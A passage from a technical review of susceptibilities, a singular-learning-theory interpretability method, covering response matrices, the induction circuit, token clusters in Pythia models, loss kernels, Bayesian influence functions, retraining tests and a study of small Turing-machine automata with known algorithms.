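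Suppose a component has a single weight $v$, and the loss is $v^2$ on half of all tokens and constant in $v$ on the rest. The average loss is then $v^2/2$, up to an additive constant. If $v$ is normally distributed in the cloud with variance $s$, the susceptibility is $-s^2/2$ for the first kind of token and $+s^2/2$ for the second. The sign is negative for the first kind because more data of that kind would make the valley steeper and hold $v$ closer to its trained value.

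Baker and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the component helps predict the token ("expression") and a positive score as a sign that it works against the token ("suppression"). But the scores are relative to the average token, whose score is zero by construction, so a positive score shows only that the token depends on the component less than average. In the example, the second kind of token gets a positive score even though the component has no effect on it. Other evidence is needed to show that a component opposes a token.

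The same calculation works for a component with many weights if the loss is close to quadratic. Let $H$ be the component's Hessian for the average loss, $H_{xy}$ its Hessian for one token's loss, and $\Sigma=(n\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}$ the covariance of the sampled weights. Then

$$\chi^C_{xy}\approx-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(H\,\Sigma\,(H_{xy}-H)\,\Sigma\bigr).$$

The susceptibility compares one token's curvature with the average curvature. K-FAC loses this per-token information by averaging over tokens, and susceptibilities mainly add it back to a curvature ranking. Sampling can also detect changes in the loss beyond second order.

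### The response matrix

Measuring many tokens and many components gives a table of numbers, the response matrix $X$, with one row per token and one column per component. (Some papers swap the two.) A singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum,

$$X=\sum_k s_k\,a_kb_k^{\top},$$

with the largest $s_k$ first. The vector $a_k$ has one entry for each token and $b_k$ has one for each component, so each term pairs a pattern in the data with a group of components that respond to it together. Baker and colleagues call this way of looking for circuits structural inference.

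Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, an introduction to the theory, demonstrate the principle on a simulated magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. A wall of empty sites splits the right half of the grid into a top part $B$ and a bottom part $C$. The left half, $A$, is open to both. They measured the covariance between each of six spins and the total magnetization of each region. Every spin covaried most with its own region, with values of about 25 to 41. Spins in $B$ had covariances of only 0 to 1 with $C$, and vice versa, because the wall separates them. One spin in the upper part of $A$ had covariances of about 15 with $B$ and 3 with $C$, so the covariances also reflected its position within $A$.

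The contrast in this demonstration depends on temperature. In a similar grid, divided in half by a wall with a small gap, a spin's covariance with its own half was over 25 times its covariance with the other half at one temperature, but the ratio fell toward 1 near the point where the whole magnet aligns. Researchers who sample from a neural network also have to choose a temperature, without knowing in advance which one gives the clearest contrast. Elliott and Murfet also knew where the wall was when they drew regions $A$, $B$ and $C$, but nobody knows where the corresponding boundaries are in a language model.

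### The induction circuit in a small language model

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the attention-only model with 3 million weights and 16 heads whose developmental stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. The model was a good choice because earlier ablations had shown which heads form the induction circuit. They used 13 parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and a few mixed or additional datasets. The parts of the Pile included code, legal opinions, patents, emails and mathematics problems. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and decomposed the response matrix for each layer separately.

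| Component | Share of variance, layer 1 | Share of variance, layer 2 | Tokens it separates | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets from word beginnings and spaces | all respond alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings from repeated sequences | the induction circuit from all other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets from other tokens | includes three known bracket heads |

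The main result is that the second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. Its entries were positive for all five heads in the circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second, and negative for the other eleven. The eight heads in each layer can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so if every division were equally likely, the chance of getting the right one in both layers would be about 1 in 16,000. The same division appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. In the data, the component picks out tokens that complete a repeated pair, which are the tokens an induction circuit predicts.

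This component accounts for less than 2% of the variance in either layer, so almost everything in the matrix is something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that the dominant first component reflects the model's ability to divide text into words. A detail of their estimator may explain at least part of it. In a true covariance, all the averages come from one distribution. Following their formal definition of the observable, Baker and colleagues average $\phi_C$ over samples that vary only the head, but average the token's loss over samples that vary every weight. This adds an extra term to each score,

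$$\langle\phi_C\rangle_{\text{head}}\Bigl(\langle\ell_{xy}-L\rangle_{\text{all}}-\langle\ell_{xy}-L\rangle_{\text{head}}\Bigr).$$

Disturbing all the weights should damage the model far more than disturbing one head, so the first average in the bracket, which is the same for every head, probably dominates. After each column is rescaled to the same variance, the extra term would look like one pattern shared by all heads. It would be positive for tokens that an intact model predicts easily and a damaged one does not, such as word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets. The first component has this pattern. The second component contrasts heads with each other, so this explanation does not undermine the induction result.

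Some individual scores depend on what a token means in its context. On scientific papers, one first-layer head's scores for the token "to" formed two separate groups, one for the English word and the other for the LaTeX arrow command. One induction head's scores were positive for slashes in web addresses and negative for slashes between alternatives.

Baker and colleagues also compared the scores with zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero and measures how much the loss on each token changes. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, which they take as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information. But ablation is the usual causal test of what a head does, so the result also means that a token's susceptibility is a poor predictor of how much its loss would change without the head. The induction result is still credible because ablations had already established what those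 heads do. A new group of heads found in a response matrix would still need its own causal test.

### Maps of a model over training

*Structural Inference* mostly examines a finished model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it can be treated as a point in 16-dimensional space. They plotted these points in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep nearby points together, and colored them by token type, using eight categories. They compared the results to maps of a developing embryo.

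The finished map is long and thin, and Wang and colleagues call it the "rainbow serpent" because the colors form stripes along it. At step 900, the colors had separated little. Between steps 900 and 9,000, word beginnings moved toward one end and word endings toward the other. As the induction circuit formed, repeated sequences separated from the other tokens and the serpent's body thickened. The maps for four training runs looked much alike.

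The maps also showed a group of spaces, newlines and similar tokens separating from the main body to form what Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". They link it to a mechanism for counting spaces, which earlier studies of this model had not noticed. Finding a mechanism that nobody was looking for is a point in favor of the approach. However, the mechanism may be important only in this model. Wang and colleagues attribute its importance partly to the tokenizer, which has only 5,000 tokens and often has to represent spaces separately.

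UMAP can mislead because it does not preserve large-scale distances and tends to show points as evenly spread even when they are not. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret only large features and check them against averages of the original scores. The serpent's length, for instance, is a real feature of the data, because the first principal component explains about 95% of the variance at the end of training. But if much of that component comes from the estimator, so does the serpent's length. The colors are also less informative than they look, because five of the eight categories depend only on the token itself. A map can separate those categories without containing any information about how the model uses context. The repeated sequences are a better test because only the earlier text distinguishes them from other tokens.

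### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, giving 780,000 susceptibility vectors with 32 entries each. Instead of relying on a map, they searched for clusters in the full space:

1. Rescale each column to the same variance and subtract the mean of each row. The second step removes the response that all components share.
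2. Connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbors.
3. Pick a token at random and rank the others by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the start would visit them.
4. Going down this ranking, find the group whose connections lead least often outside it. Keep the group if it has at least 20 tokens and is not just a piece of the crowded center.
5. Remove the tokens already examined and repeat.

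The search found 510 clusters, which average 976 tokens each and together contain about 64% of the tokens. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks used for multiplication and for emphasis fall in different clusters, as do opening parentheses after function names and before multiple-choice options. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In web pages, the opening bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag have separate clusters.

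Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters using modes, which are patterns obtained by a singular value decomposition of the probabilities $q(y\mid x)$ that token $y$ follows context $x$. Suppose some contexts always continue with a capitalized word, others always with a new line, and a third kind with either, equally often. One mode captures what the continuations have in common and the other captures the contrast between them. The third kind of context has no weight on the contrast. In general, they prove that

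$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi .$$

The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much a pair of modes contributes to $y$ following $x$, and it depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities.

The formula also implies that if two tokens have nearly the same $s_{\alpha\beta}$, their vectors will be close together in almost any model, so a cluster may reflect a regularity in the text rather than a mechanism in the network. The model affects which regularities produce a strong response. In the embryology maps, the separation by token type was mostly absent early in training and developed later. The clusters therefore evidently require a trained model, but they don't show how the model produces its predictions.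 The match between modes and clusters also remains a hypothesis, because nobody can calculate the modes of real text.

Gordon and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 label each cluster, and people then reviewed the labels. They also read 30 random clusters closely and found that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. This is reasonable evidence that the clusters are coherent, but the readers saw only the text. A label such as "months and seasons" describes the inputs but not what the 32 components do with them.

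### What a match with a sparse autoencoder means

Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against SAE features. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used features from three layers of Pythia-70M. They took up to 30 examples from each cluster, with about 60 tokens of text around each. A feature counted as active on an example if its value at the target token was at least 0.1 and among the top 10% in that stretch of text. A feature matched a cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the examples.

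By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. Most of these features were active on less than 5% of examples from other, randomly chosen clusters, so they were not active everywhere.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the three layers have 98,304 features in total and many clusters consist only of occurrences of a single token. A feature that responds to every opening parenthesis would match both the cluster of parentheses after function names and the cluster of parentheses before multiple-choice options. It would still be rare in random clusters, since few of them contain parentheses. A match therefore doesn't show that the SAE separates the two uses, which is the more interesting claim about susceptibilities. Comparing each feature with other clusters of the same token would test this.

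Little is known about the 251 clusters without a match. Some may correspond to several overlapping features, because an SAE can activate many features on one token while the clustering puts each token in at most one cluster. Others may have features that fall just short of 80%, or that exist in Pythia-14M but not in the larger model. Some may be patterns that SAEs miss, and some may be unimportant in both models. Gordon and colleagues caution that the match rate shows consistency between the methods but no one-to-one correspondence.

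They also repeated the measurements on five larger Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. Tokens that shared a cluster in Pythia-14M still tended to be neighbors in the larger models. But searching each larger model afresh turned up only 241 to 358 clusters, most of which had already been found in Pythia-14M. Larger models surely respond to more patterns, so the method seems to lose detail as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest that harder sampling, noisier distances and a greater mixture of patterns may all contribute.

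### Comparing inputs with each other

Two related methods use the same kind of samples without choosing a component. *The Loss Kernel* defines the similarity of two inputs $z$ and $z'$ as the covariance of their losses,

$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\bigr),$$

usually rescaled to a correlation. Two inputs are similar if the same changes to the weights help or harm both. If a network handled two tasks with entirely separate weights, and the loss were a sum of one part for each task, the covariance between inputs from different tasks would be zero.

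The first test used a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97 perfectly. Among 10,000 inputs, covariances between inputs from different tasks were close to zero, while those between inputs from the same task were much larger. The addition and division inputs formed two clear clusters, with a small third cluster for division problems in which the number being divided is zero. A single score based on the average rise in each input's loss also helped tell the tasks apart, ranking a random input from one task above a random input from the other 93.1% of the time.

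This result confirms that the method can detect a separation, but the setup made the separation easy to detect. Addition and division used different vocabularies, so the embedding weights for one task had no effect on the other. Nobody has established whether the rest of the network also uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

The second test used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes belong to a hierarchy taken from the dictionary database WordNet. In a map of 10,000 images, animals were separate from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and smaller regions contained dogs, birds, insects or musical instruments. An untrained network showed no such structure. The broad divisions appeared earlier in training than the finer ones. The images most similar to a given one often shared its texture, shape or color as well as its subject. However,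 some agreement with the label hierarchy is expected, because an image's loss depends on its label.

Influence functions are used to find which training examples are responsible for a given prediction. Philipp Kreer, Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed a Bayesian version in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). Their version is a susceptibility in which the observable is the loss on a test example and the shift gives more weight to one training example. It equals minus the covariance of the two losses, which is the loss kernel with the sign reversed.

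The classical influence function uses the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of the two losses and equals $-g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_j$. If the loss is close to quadratic and the cloud is small, the covariance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)\approx g_i^{\top}\,(n\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_j ,$$

so the two methods agree, up to a scale factor, when $\gamma$ is small. They part ways in singular models, where $H$ has no inverse. Users of the classical method have to add an arbitrary amount of damping to the Hessian, and $\gamma$ does the same job in the Bayesian version. The samples can also reflect the curved valleys that the Hessian misses.

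For a large network, Hessian-based methods usually rely on a refinement of K-FAC, which they must fit before computing a gradient for each training example they score. The Bayesian version needs neither step, but it has to run every example through the network again at each sampled weight setting. Its estimates also contain sampling noise. With 400 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would typically be off by about 0.05, and successive SGLD samples are not independent. This noise matters when looking for a few influential examples among millions. The usual test of accuracy is to retrain a model on different subsets of the data and compare the results with the predictions. Kreer and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on such tests.

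### Predictions tested by retraining

Retraining is also the best test of susceptibilities. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, ran this test on a problem from physics. They filled each site of a 16 × 16 grid with probability $h$ and kept only the grids in which filled sites formed an unbroken path from bottom to top. They then trained a transformer with about 15 million weights to predict these grids one site at a time, using values of $h$ between 0.35 and 0.6.

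Most sites have little to do with the path but dominate the loss, so Hitchcock and colleagues separated out the part of the susceptibility due to critical sites, which must be filled for a path to remain possible given the sites so far. This part was largest at low $h$ throughout training. They inferred that grids with low $h$ are the most useful for learning about paths. To test this, they trained new models on data weighted toward low or high $h$ and had them complete half-finished grids. As predicted, models trained on more low-$h$ data learned to build tall connected clusters sooner, and those trained on more high-$h$ data learned to do so later.

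The overall susceptibility did not help in this way. It was negative below the middle of the range and positive above it, only because the model fit average grids best. The useful prediction required knowing in advance which sites matter, and someone who knew this might have guessed the answer anyway, since a path through a sparse grid has fewer alternatives and so depends on more critical sites.

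Hitchcock and colleagues also tried simpler measurements. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with $h$, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to use. But the dot product between the gradient for each $h$ and the gradient for critical sites put the values of $h$ in a consistent order throughout training, although it changed sign twice while the model was learning about paths. The susceptibility was clearer, but the dot product contained some of the same information and takes much less compute.

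Their second experiment had no natural quantity like $h$ to vary, so they created one. The transformer predicted the motion of 64 particles in a box, and they gave extra weight to states with large collision forces $\psi(x)$ by multiplying the data distribution by $e^{h\psi(x)}$. The susceptibility is then

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}_w\bigl(\phi(w),\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(\psi(x),\ell(x,w))\bigr).$$

The susceptibility of the attention heads taken together changed from positive to negative just as the error on colliding particles dropped rapidly, while the susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat. The heads were the obvious place to look because particles in this model can exchange information only through attention. The error on collisions is a more direct measure of when the ability emerged, but the susceptibility helps to locate it within the network.

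In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the method to agents in a grid world. They argue that it reveals internal changes that don't show in the agents' behavior. Wang and Murfet invert the response matrix to choose training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to models that score other models' answers.

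### Simpler baselines and the sampler

Researchers can also find clusters of tokens without a posterior, and Gordon and colleagues mention two earlier examples. Fahim Dalvi and colleagues found 1,000 clusters in the activations of the language model BERT in 2022, and Eric Michaud and colleagues clustered tokens by their loss gradients in 2023. Most of the gradient clusters involved predicting a single token, whereas many of the susceptibility clusters combine different tokens. These results come from different models and algorithms, so a fair comparison would run the same search for clusters on the activations, gradients and susceptibilities of the same 780,000 tokens.

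Gordon and colleagues did make one such comparison, with plain random noise. They set $n\beta$ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves only the penalty on distance from the trained weights. The search then found 288 clusters instead of 510, and they were smaller and less varied. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The loss landscape therefore contributes something. However, removing the loss term also makes the noise larger in the steepest directions, which does more damage to the model. Trying several smaller amounts of noise would show how much of the difference is due to the shape of the landscape.

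This matters because the loss only weakly constrained the samples to begin with. For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues used $n\beta=3$ and $\gamma=300$, so the soft threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is a curvature of 100. In a direction with curvature 1, the loss reduces the variance of the samples by only about 1%. The threshold is 10 with Baker and colleagues' settings, and 0.01 with Hitchcock and colleagues' settings for the grids. In the language models, the samples therefore spread about equally in all directions except those with the highest curvature. If that spread is also small, the loss kernel reduces to a dot product of gradients divided by $\gamma$, which takes far less computation.

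The cloud of sampled weights may not be small. With $\gamma=300$, the penalty alone lets each weight vary with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that when a similar sampler estimated the LLC of Pythia-1B, standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they tightened the penalty enough to preserve the predictions, the loss no longer had any noticeable effect on the samples. If the same is true of susceptibilities in large models, the scores describe how a fairly badly damaged network behaves. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of sampler settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood, and Hitchcock and colleagues did not study it systematically.

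### Components chosen by hand

A response matrix can group the chosen components but not split them. Baker and colleagues chose attention heads, so they could only find sets of heads. VPD's results suggest that one mechanism can span parts of several heads. Two mechanisms can also share a head, and that head's column then mixes their responses. The number of components also limits the detail. With 32 columns, the matrix has at most 32 independent patterns, far fewer than the 510 clusters, so most clusters must correspond to different mixtures of the same few responses.

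Researchers could choose smaller components, such as a single matrix or, after a change of basis, one of VPD's subcomponents. But each component needs its own sampling run, which makes this expensive. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on sampling for the 384 attention heads in a single checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. At the same price per component, sampling for the roughly 10,000 subcomponents that VPD found in a much smaller model would cost about $130,000.

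In a language model, there is also no known correct answer to show whether a different choice of components would have been better. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Interpretability for Turing Machines* by measuring susceptibilities in automata whose algorithms they can read directly.

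## A test on small automata whose algorithm is known

A small automaton's whole algorithm is a short, readable table, so researchers have a correct answer to check their results against, which they lack for a language model. Snikkers and colleagues estimate susceptibilities for 38,019 such tables and check the results against features of the tables.

### Two routes to the same answer

The automata are Turing machines that never alter the tape and always move right, so each rule specifies only the next state. The input is a string of the letters A and B or of the digits 0 and 1, and the automaton must accept any string that contains an A or a 0. There are 28 test strings, of length one to three. Every run lasts five steps, and the tape is blank after the end of the string. The automaton has a start state, accept and reject states that it can never leave, and two spare states, $s_1$ and $s_2$,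 with no prescribed role.

Two of the automata, $M_1$ and $M_4$, give the same answers by different routes:

| Input | States of $M_1$ | States of $M_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| BBA (accept) | start, start, start, $s_1$, accept | start, $s_1$, $s_2$, accept |
| BBB (reject) | start, start, start, start, $s_2$, reject | start, $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_1$, reject |

Snikkers and colleagues call an automaton path-separable if the spare states can be divided between an accept side and a reject side so that no run enters the wrong side. $M_1$ is path-separable because it stays in the start state until it reads an A, a 0 or a blank, and after that only accepted strings pass through $s_1$ and only rejected strings pass through $s_2$. $M_4$ is not path-separable because it leaves the start state at once and alternates between the spare states as it reads more Bs, so strings with either outcome can pass through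 both.

The table has 15 free entries, one for each combination of five symbols (including the blank) and three states that the automaton can leave. Each entry can be any of the five states, which gives about 30.5 billion possible tables. Of these, 18,980,499 produce the correct answer for all 28 strings. Many differ only in entries that no test run uses. Snikkers and colleagues set every unused entry to "stay in the same state", which leaves 38,019 distinct automata.

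They then add noise to the tables, as Murfet and Troiani did, but only the next state can be misread. Each component is one entry of the table, and each shift in the data gives slightly more weight to one input. Every automaton therefore has a response matrix with 28 rows and 15 columns.

### Separate routes give low-rank blocks

One block of this matrix contains the responses of reject-side entries to accepted strings, and another contains the responses of accept-side entries to rejected strings. By the first theorem, if the automaton is path-separable, each of these blocks has rank at most 2, which means that all its columns are combinations of the same two lists of numbers.

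The proof rests on the fact that an accepted string never uses an entry on the reject side. Let $\ell_x$ be the loss on input $x$ and $L$ the average loss. Up to a constant factor for each entry $C$, the susceptibility is

$$-\langle L(\ell_x-L)\rangle_C+\langle L\rangle_C\,\langle \ell_x-L\rangle_{\text{all}} .$$

The averages marked $C$ are over tables in which only that entry is noisy, while the one marked "all" lets every entry vary. If the run on $x$ never reads entry $C$, noise in that entry alone cannot cause a mistake, so $\ell_x$ is zero throughout the first average. The expression becomes

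$$\langle L^2\rangle_C+\langle L\rangle_C\,b_x ,\qquad b_x=\langle \ell_x-L\rangle_{\text{all}} .$$

Every column in the block is therefore a constant plus a multiple of the same list $b_x$, and the rank cannot exceed 2.

The list $b_x$ appears only because the estimator, like Baker and colleagues', combines two distributions. If all the averages came from tables in which only $C$ was noisy, each column would be constant and the bound would be 1. The theorem thus gives an exact example of a pattern that appears in many columns but reflects nothing about the individual components.

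For $M_1$, with $s_1$ on the accept side and $s_2$ on the reject side, the two blocks have ranks 1 and 2. For $M_4$, the same blocks have ranks 4 and 5, where the maximum for blocks with five columns is 5. No other division of the spare states keeps both blocks within the bound.

### Relabeling the automaton

The second theorem concerns symmetry. $M_1$ treats A exactly like 0 and B exactly like 1, so swapping A with 0 and B with 1 throughout its table changes nothing. Another automaton, $M_3$, uses the spare state $s_1$ for letters and the spare state $s_2$ for digits. Its table stays the same only if we swap $s_1$ and $s_2$ along with the symbols.

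Snikkers and colleagues prove that the response matrix has the same symmetry as the table. If a relabeling $a$ of the symbols and $s$ of the states leaves the table unchanged, then

$$\chi_x^{(\sigma,q)}=\chi_{a(x)}^{(a(\sigma),\,s(q))}$$

for every input $x$, symbol $\sigma$ and state $q$. In $M_3$, for instance, the entry for reading B in state $s_1$ responds to the input BBA exactly as the entry for reading 1 in state $s_2$ responds to 110.

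The proof applies the relabeling to every noisy table in the cloud around the automaton. This leaves the original table fixed and rearranges the others without changing volume. A relabeled table errs on 110 with the same probability as the table it came from errs on BBA. The two inputs are equally common, so the average loss is also unchanged, and the two covariances must be equal. The argument requires a prior that is unchanged by the relabeling and a universal machine that doesn't depend on the order of the entries.

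Sampling noise can break this symmetry in the estimates. Snikkers and colleagues measure how much it does so with a symmetry defect, which is 0 if the relabeling leaves the estimated matrix unchanged and 1 if it reverses every sign.

| Automaton | Defect when swapping symbols | Defect when swapping symbols and spare states |
|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | **0.040** | 0.297 |
| $M_3$ | 0.253 | **0.016** |
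| $M_4$ | **0.011** | 0.217 |
| $M_5$ | **0.005** | **0.005** |

Bold type marks the symmetries each automaton has. $M_5$ has both because it never uses a spare state. The defects are small wherever the theorem predicts zero and much larger elsewhere.

### How the susceptibilities were estimated

The sampler is related to SGLD but designed for probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Because there are only 28 inputs, Snikkers and colleagues can compute the loss and its gradient exactly, without mini-batch noise. For each distribution, they run four chains at an inverse temperature of 30, each with 500 steps of burn-in followed by 3,000 steps of sampling. The prior alone gives each entry its correct value with an average probability of 0.96, which holds the samples close to the automaton.

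As a check, they ran a second, more elaborate sampler on one automaton and compared the results using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. With a gentler prior, the two samplers' results scored at least 0.988. With the prior used in the experiments, the score was only 0.49, which is within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 found for pairs of automata with quite different routes, such as $M_1$ and $M_4$. It is unclear which sampler is inaccurate, because the second one took almost an hour for a single automaton at this setting. The individual susceptibilities may therefore be inaccurate, even in a problem this small.

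### The results for 38,019 automata

Every path-separable automaton satisfied the rank bound, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the estimates are guaranteed to satisfy it. The argument about unread entries applies to each sample separately, so the estimates satisfy the bound, up to rounding error, for any number of samples and even with a bad sampler.

The converse has no proof, but it also held in every case tested. For every automaton that is not path-separable, all four ways of dividing the spare states gave at least one block with a rank above 2. A matrix of rank 2 has only two nonzero singular values, and in the blocks that had to satisfy the bound, the third was less than a ten-millionth of the first. In the blocks that exceeded the bound, the median third value was about half the first, which is far too large to be sampling noise.

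Single blocks were less reliable than the full test. With $s_1$ on the accept side and $s_2$ on the reject side, the block for accepted strings exceeded the bound in 99.8% of the automata for which this division fails. The block for rejected strings had rank 2 in most automata, whether or not the division worked. The converse is also untested on the nearly 19 million tables with other values in their unread entries. Those entries could affect the estimates, because a noisy run can enter states that a normal run never reaches.

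Ablation is a much simpler way to find path-separable automata. Redirecting one entry of the table to the reject state changes the answer for an accepted string if and only if the run reads that entry, because the automaton can never leave the reject state. For rejected strings, the entry is redirected to the accept state instead. Testing every entry on every string takes 420 short runs and shows exactly which states each string visits. The experiment therefore establishes that the response matrix contains this information, but ablation would have found it too, without sampling and with a proof in both directions.

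The symmetry results also hold across the whole set. For the swap of symbols, the median defect was 0.015 among automata that treat the two alphabets alike and 0.183 among the rest. For the swap of symbols and spare states, the medians were 0.016 and 0.191. Snikkers and colleagues report no exact converse like the one for ranks.

### Clusters with and without an explanation

Snikkers and colleagues also treated each matrix as a point in a 420-dimensional space and looked for patterns among the points. The first principal component mostly tracks path separation. It has a correlation of −0.97 with the share of intermediate steps that a run spends on the wrong side, and of 0.84 with the average time an automaton takes to reach a decision.

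The symmetries appear as reflections in the next two components. Swapping the symbols in an automaton's table reverses its position on the third component, and swapping the spare states as well reverses its position on the second. The reflected point was typically 0.06 or 0.07 from the relabeled automaton, while the median distance between random pairs was 1.42. The theory predicts these reflections because relabeling any automaton in the set gives another one in the set. Someone who had never thought of the relabeling could still notice the mirror symmetry in the plot and look for its cause.

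Path-separable automata form a distinct cluster, and a linear classifier trained on labeled examples identified all 38,019 automata correctly when each was held out of its training data. For the finer clusters, Snikkers and colleagues found a decision tree by trial and error. Its first split separates automata that stay in the start state on both B and 1 from those that don't. This split is equivalent to path separation, so the main structural property in the experiment depends on only two entries of the table. If an automaton leaves the start state on a B, the rejected string B and the accepted string BA must pass through the same spare state. If it stays there on both symbols, accepted and rejected strings cannot share a spare state, because from that state they would read the same blanks and reach the same answer.

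The theorems don't explain the rest of the tree. Two small clusters contain automata that stay in the start state on only one of the two symbols. Among the path-separable automata, those in which both spare states accept on a blank form a disc. This disc separates from the others between inverse temperatures of 1 and 30, and further divisions appear only at 1,000. The tree describes these groups, but the theory didn't predict that they would separate or at which temperature. Someone with a single set of measurements would also have missed some of them.

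### Where the Hessian sees nothing

Second derivatives are enough to separate the paths, because a single misreading that sends an accepted string to the reject state produces curvature. Snikkers and colleagues therefore construct a smaller example to show what susceptibilities can add.

The automaton has two states, "reject" and "accept". It starts in "reject" and never leaves "accept" once it gets there. It runs for three steps on each of the inputs A, AA and AAA, all of which it should accept. Reading either an A or a blank moves it to "accept". The only possible error is staying in "reject" after reading an A, which happens with probability $w$ each time.

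On A and AA, this error is harmless because the automaton reads a blank before the run ends, and the blank always moves it to "accept". On AAA there is no blank, and the answer is wrong if all three readings fail, which has probability $w^3$. If AAA makes up a share $q$ of the inputs, the average squared error is

$$H(w)=q\,w^6 .$$

The second derivative is zero at $w=0$, just as it would be for an entry that had no effect at all. The susceptibilities are not zero. The LLC is 1/6, so at a high inverse temperature $\beta$ the variance of $H$ over the cloud is about $1/(6\beta^2)$. The squared error on A or AA is always zero, which is $H$ below the average. On AAA it is $w^6=H/q$, which is $H(1-q)/q$ above the average. Taking minus the covariance with $H$ gives

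$$\chi_{A}=\chi_{AA}\approx\frac{1}{6\beta^2},\qquad \chi_{AAA}\approx-\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{1}{6\beta^2}.$$

If the three inputs are equally common, the last value is $-1/(3\beta^2)$. More weight on AAA narrows the cloud, while more weight on A or AA widens it. With $T$ steps and inputs of up to $T$ copies of A, the loss is proportional to $w^{2T}$, and the 6 in these formulas becomes $2T$.

Snikkers and colleagues also let the machine write the wrong symbol on the tape. The head moves right after every step and never reads that symbol again, so the error can't affect the answer. The Hessian is again zero for this error, but here all the susceptibilities are zero too. The susceptibilities can therefore distinguish a direction that is flat only to second order from one that is exactly flat.

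The LLC can also be used to make this distinction, since it is 0 for the harmless writing errors alone. Susceptibilities also show that AAA is the input that exposes the error. Snikkers and colleagues interpret the positive values for A and AA as a sign that the computation corrects the error. But, as with tokens in a language model, a positive value shows only that an input depends on the component less than average.

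### Dependence on the universal machine

The geometry depends on the universal machine, so Snikkers and colleagues used two versions of the machine. The "staged" version compares the current symbol and state with each entry in turn, and a later match overwrites an earlier one. When the symbol or state is uncertain, the result depends on the order of the entries, which violates a condition of the symmetry theorem. The "lookup" version reads the symbol and state once and satisfies the conditions of both theorems.

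They used the staged machine for the main analysis of all 38,019 automata because they had spent more time studying its clusters. When they repeated the main measurements with the lookup machine, the converse again held without exception and the symmetry defects divided in the same way. The violated condition had a small but measurable effect. Swapping symbols and spare states changed the overall pattern of variation among the automata by 8.2% on the staged machine and 0.9% on the lookup machine.

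This agreement is reassuring, but the two machines are very similar. Both carry out an automaton's steps one by one, and in both, an entry has no effect on a step that doesn't use it. A machine that skips steps, like the one Murfet and Troiani imagine, could still hide the structure altogether.

### From fifteen entries to a trained network

This test uses automata instead of neural networks. Snikkers and colleagues found the automata by enumeration, and all of them answer every test input correctly. The results therefore bear on whether the local geometry contains certain structures, but not on whether training produces those structures or whether the same measurements work at a checkpoint that still makes errors.

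The rank theorem also assumes that mechanisms are completely separate, which is rare in networks. An automaton reads one entry per step and ignores the others. In a transformer, every attention head runs at every position, so changing one head's weights usually affects most predictions at least a little. A useful version of the theorem would have to bound the third singular value when two mechanisms are only mostly separate. The gap may be narrower in a network than in the automata.

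Snikkers and colleagues also chose the two kinds of structure in advance, and the correct answers divided the rows of the matrix into accepted and rejected inputs. The columns could be divided in only four ways. Even a model with 16 heads has 65,536 ways to assign them to two groups, and its tokens have no obvious corresponding division.

The symmetry theorem has a more general proof that needs only a volume-preserving change of weights that leaves both the trained network and the loss unchanged. But even if a network treats two alphabets alike, a relabeling may not leave its weights exactly unchanged, because training from a random starting point can implement the two cases slightly differently.

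## Choosing training data to change internal structure

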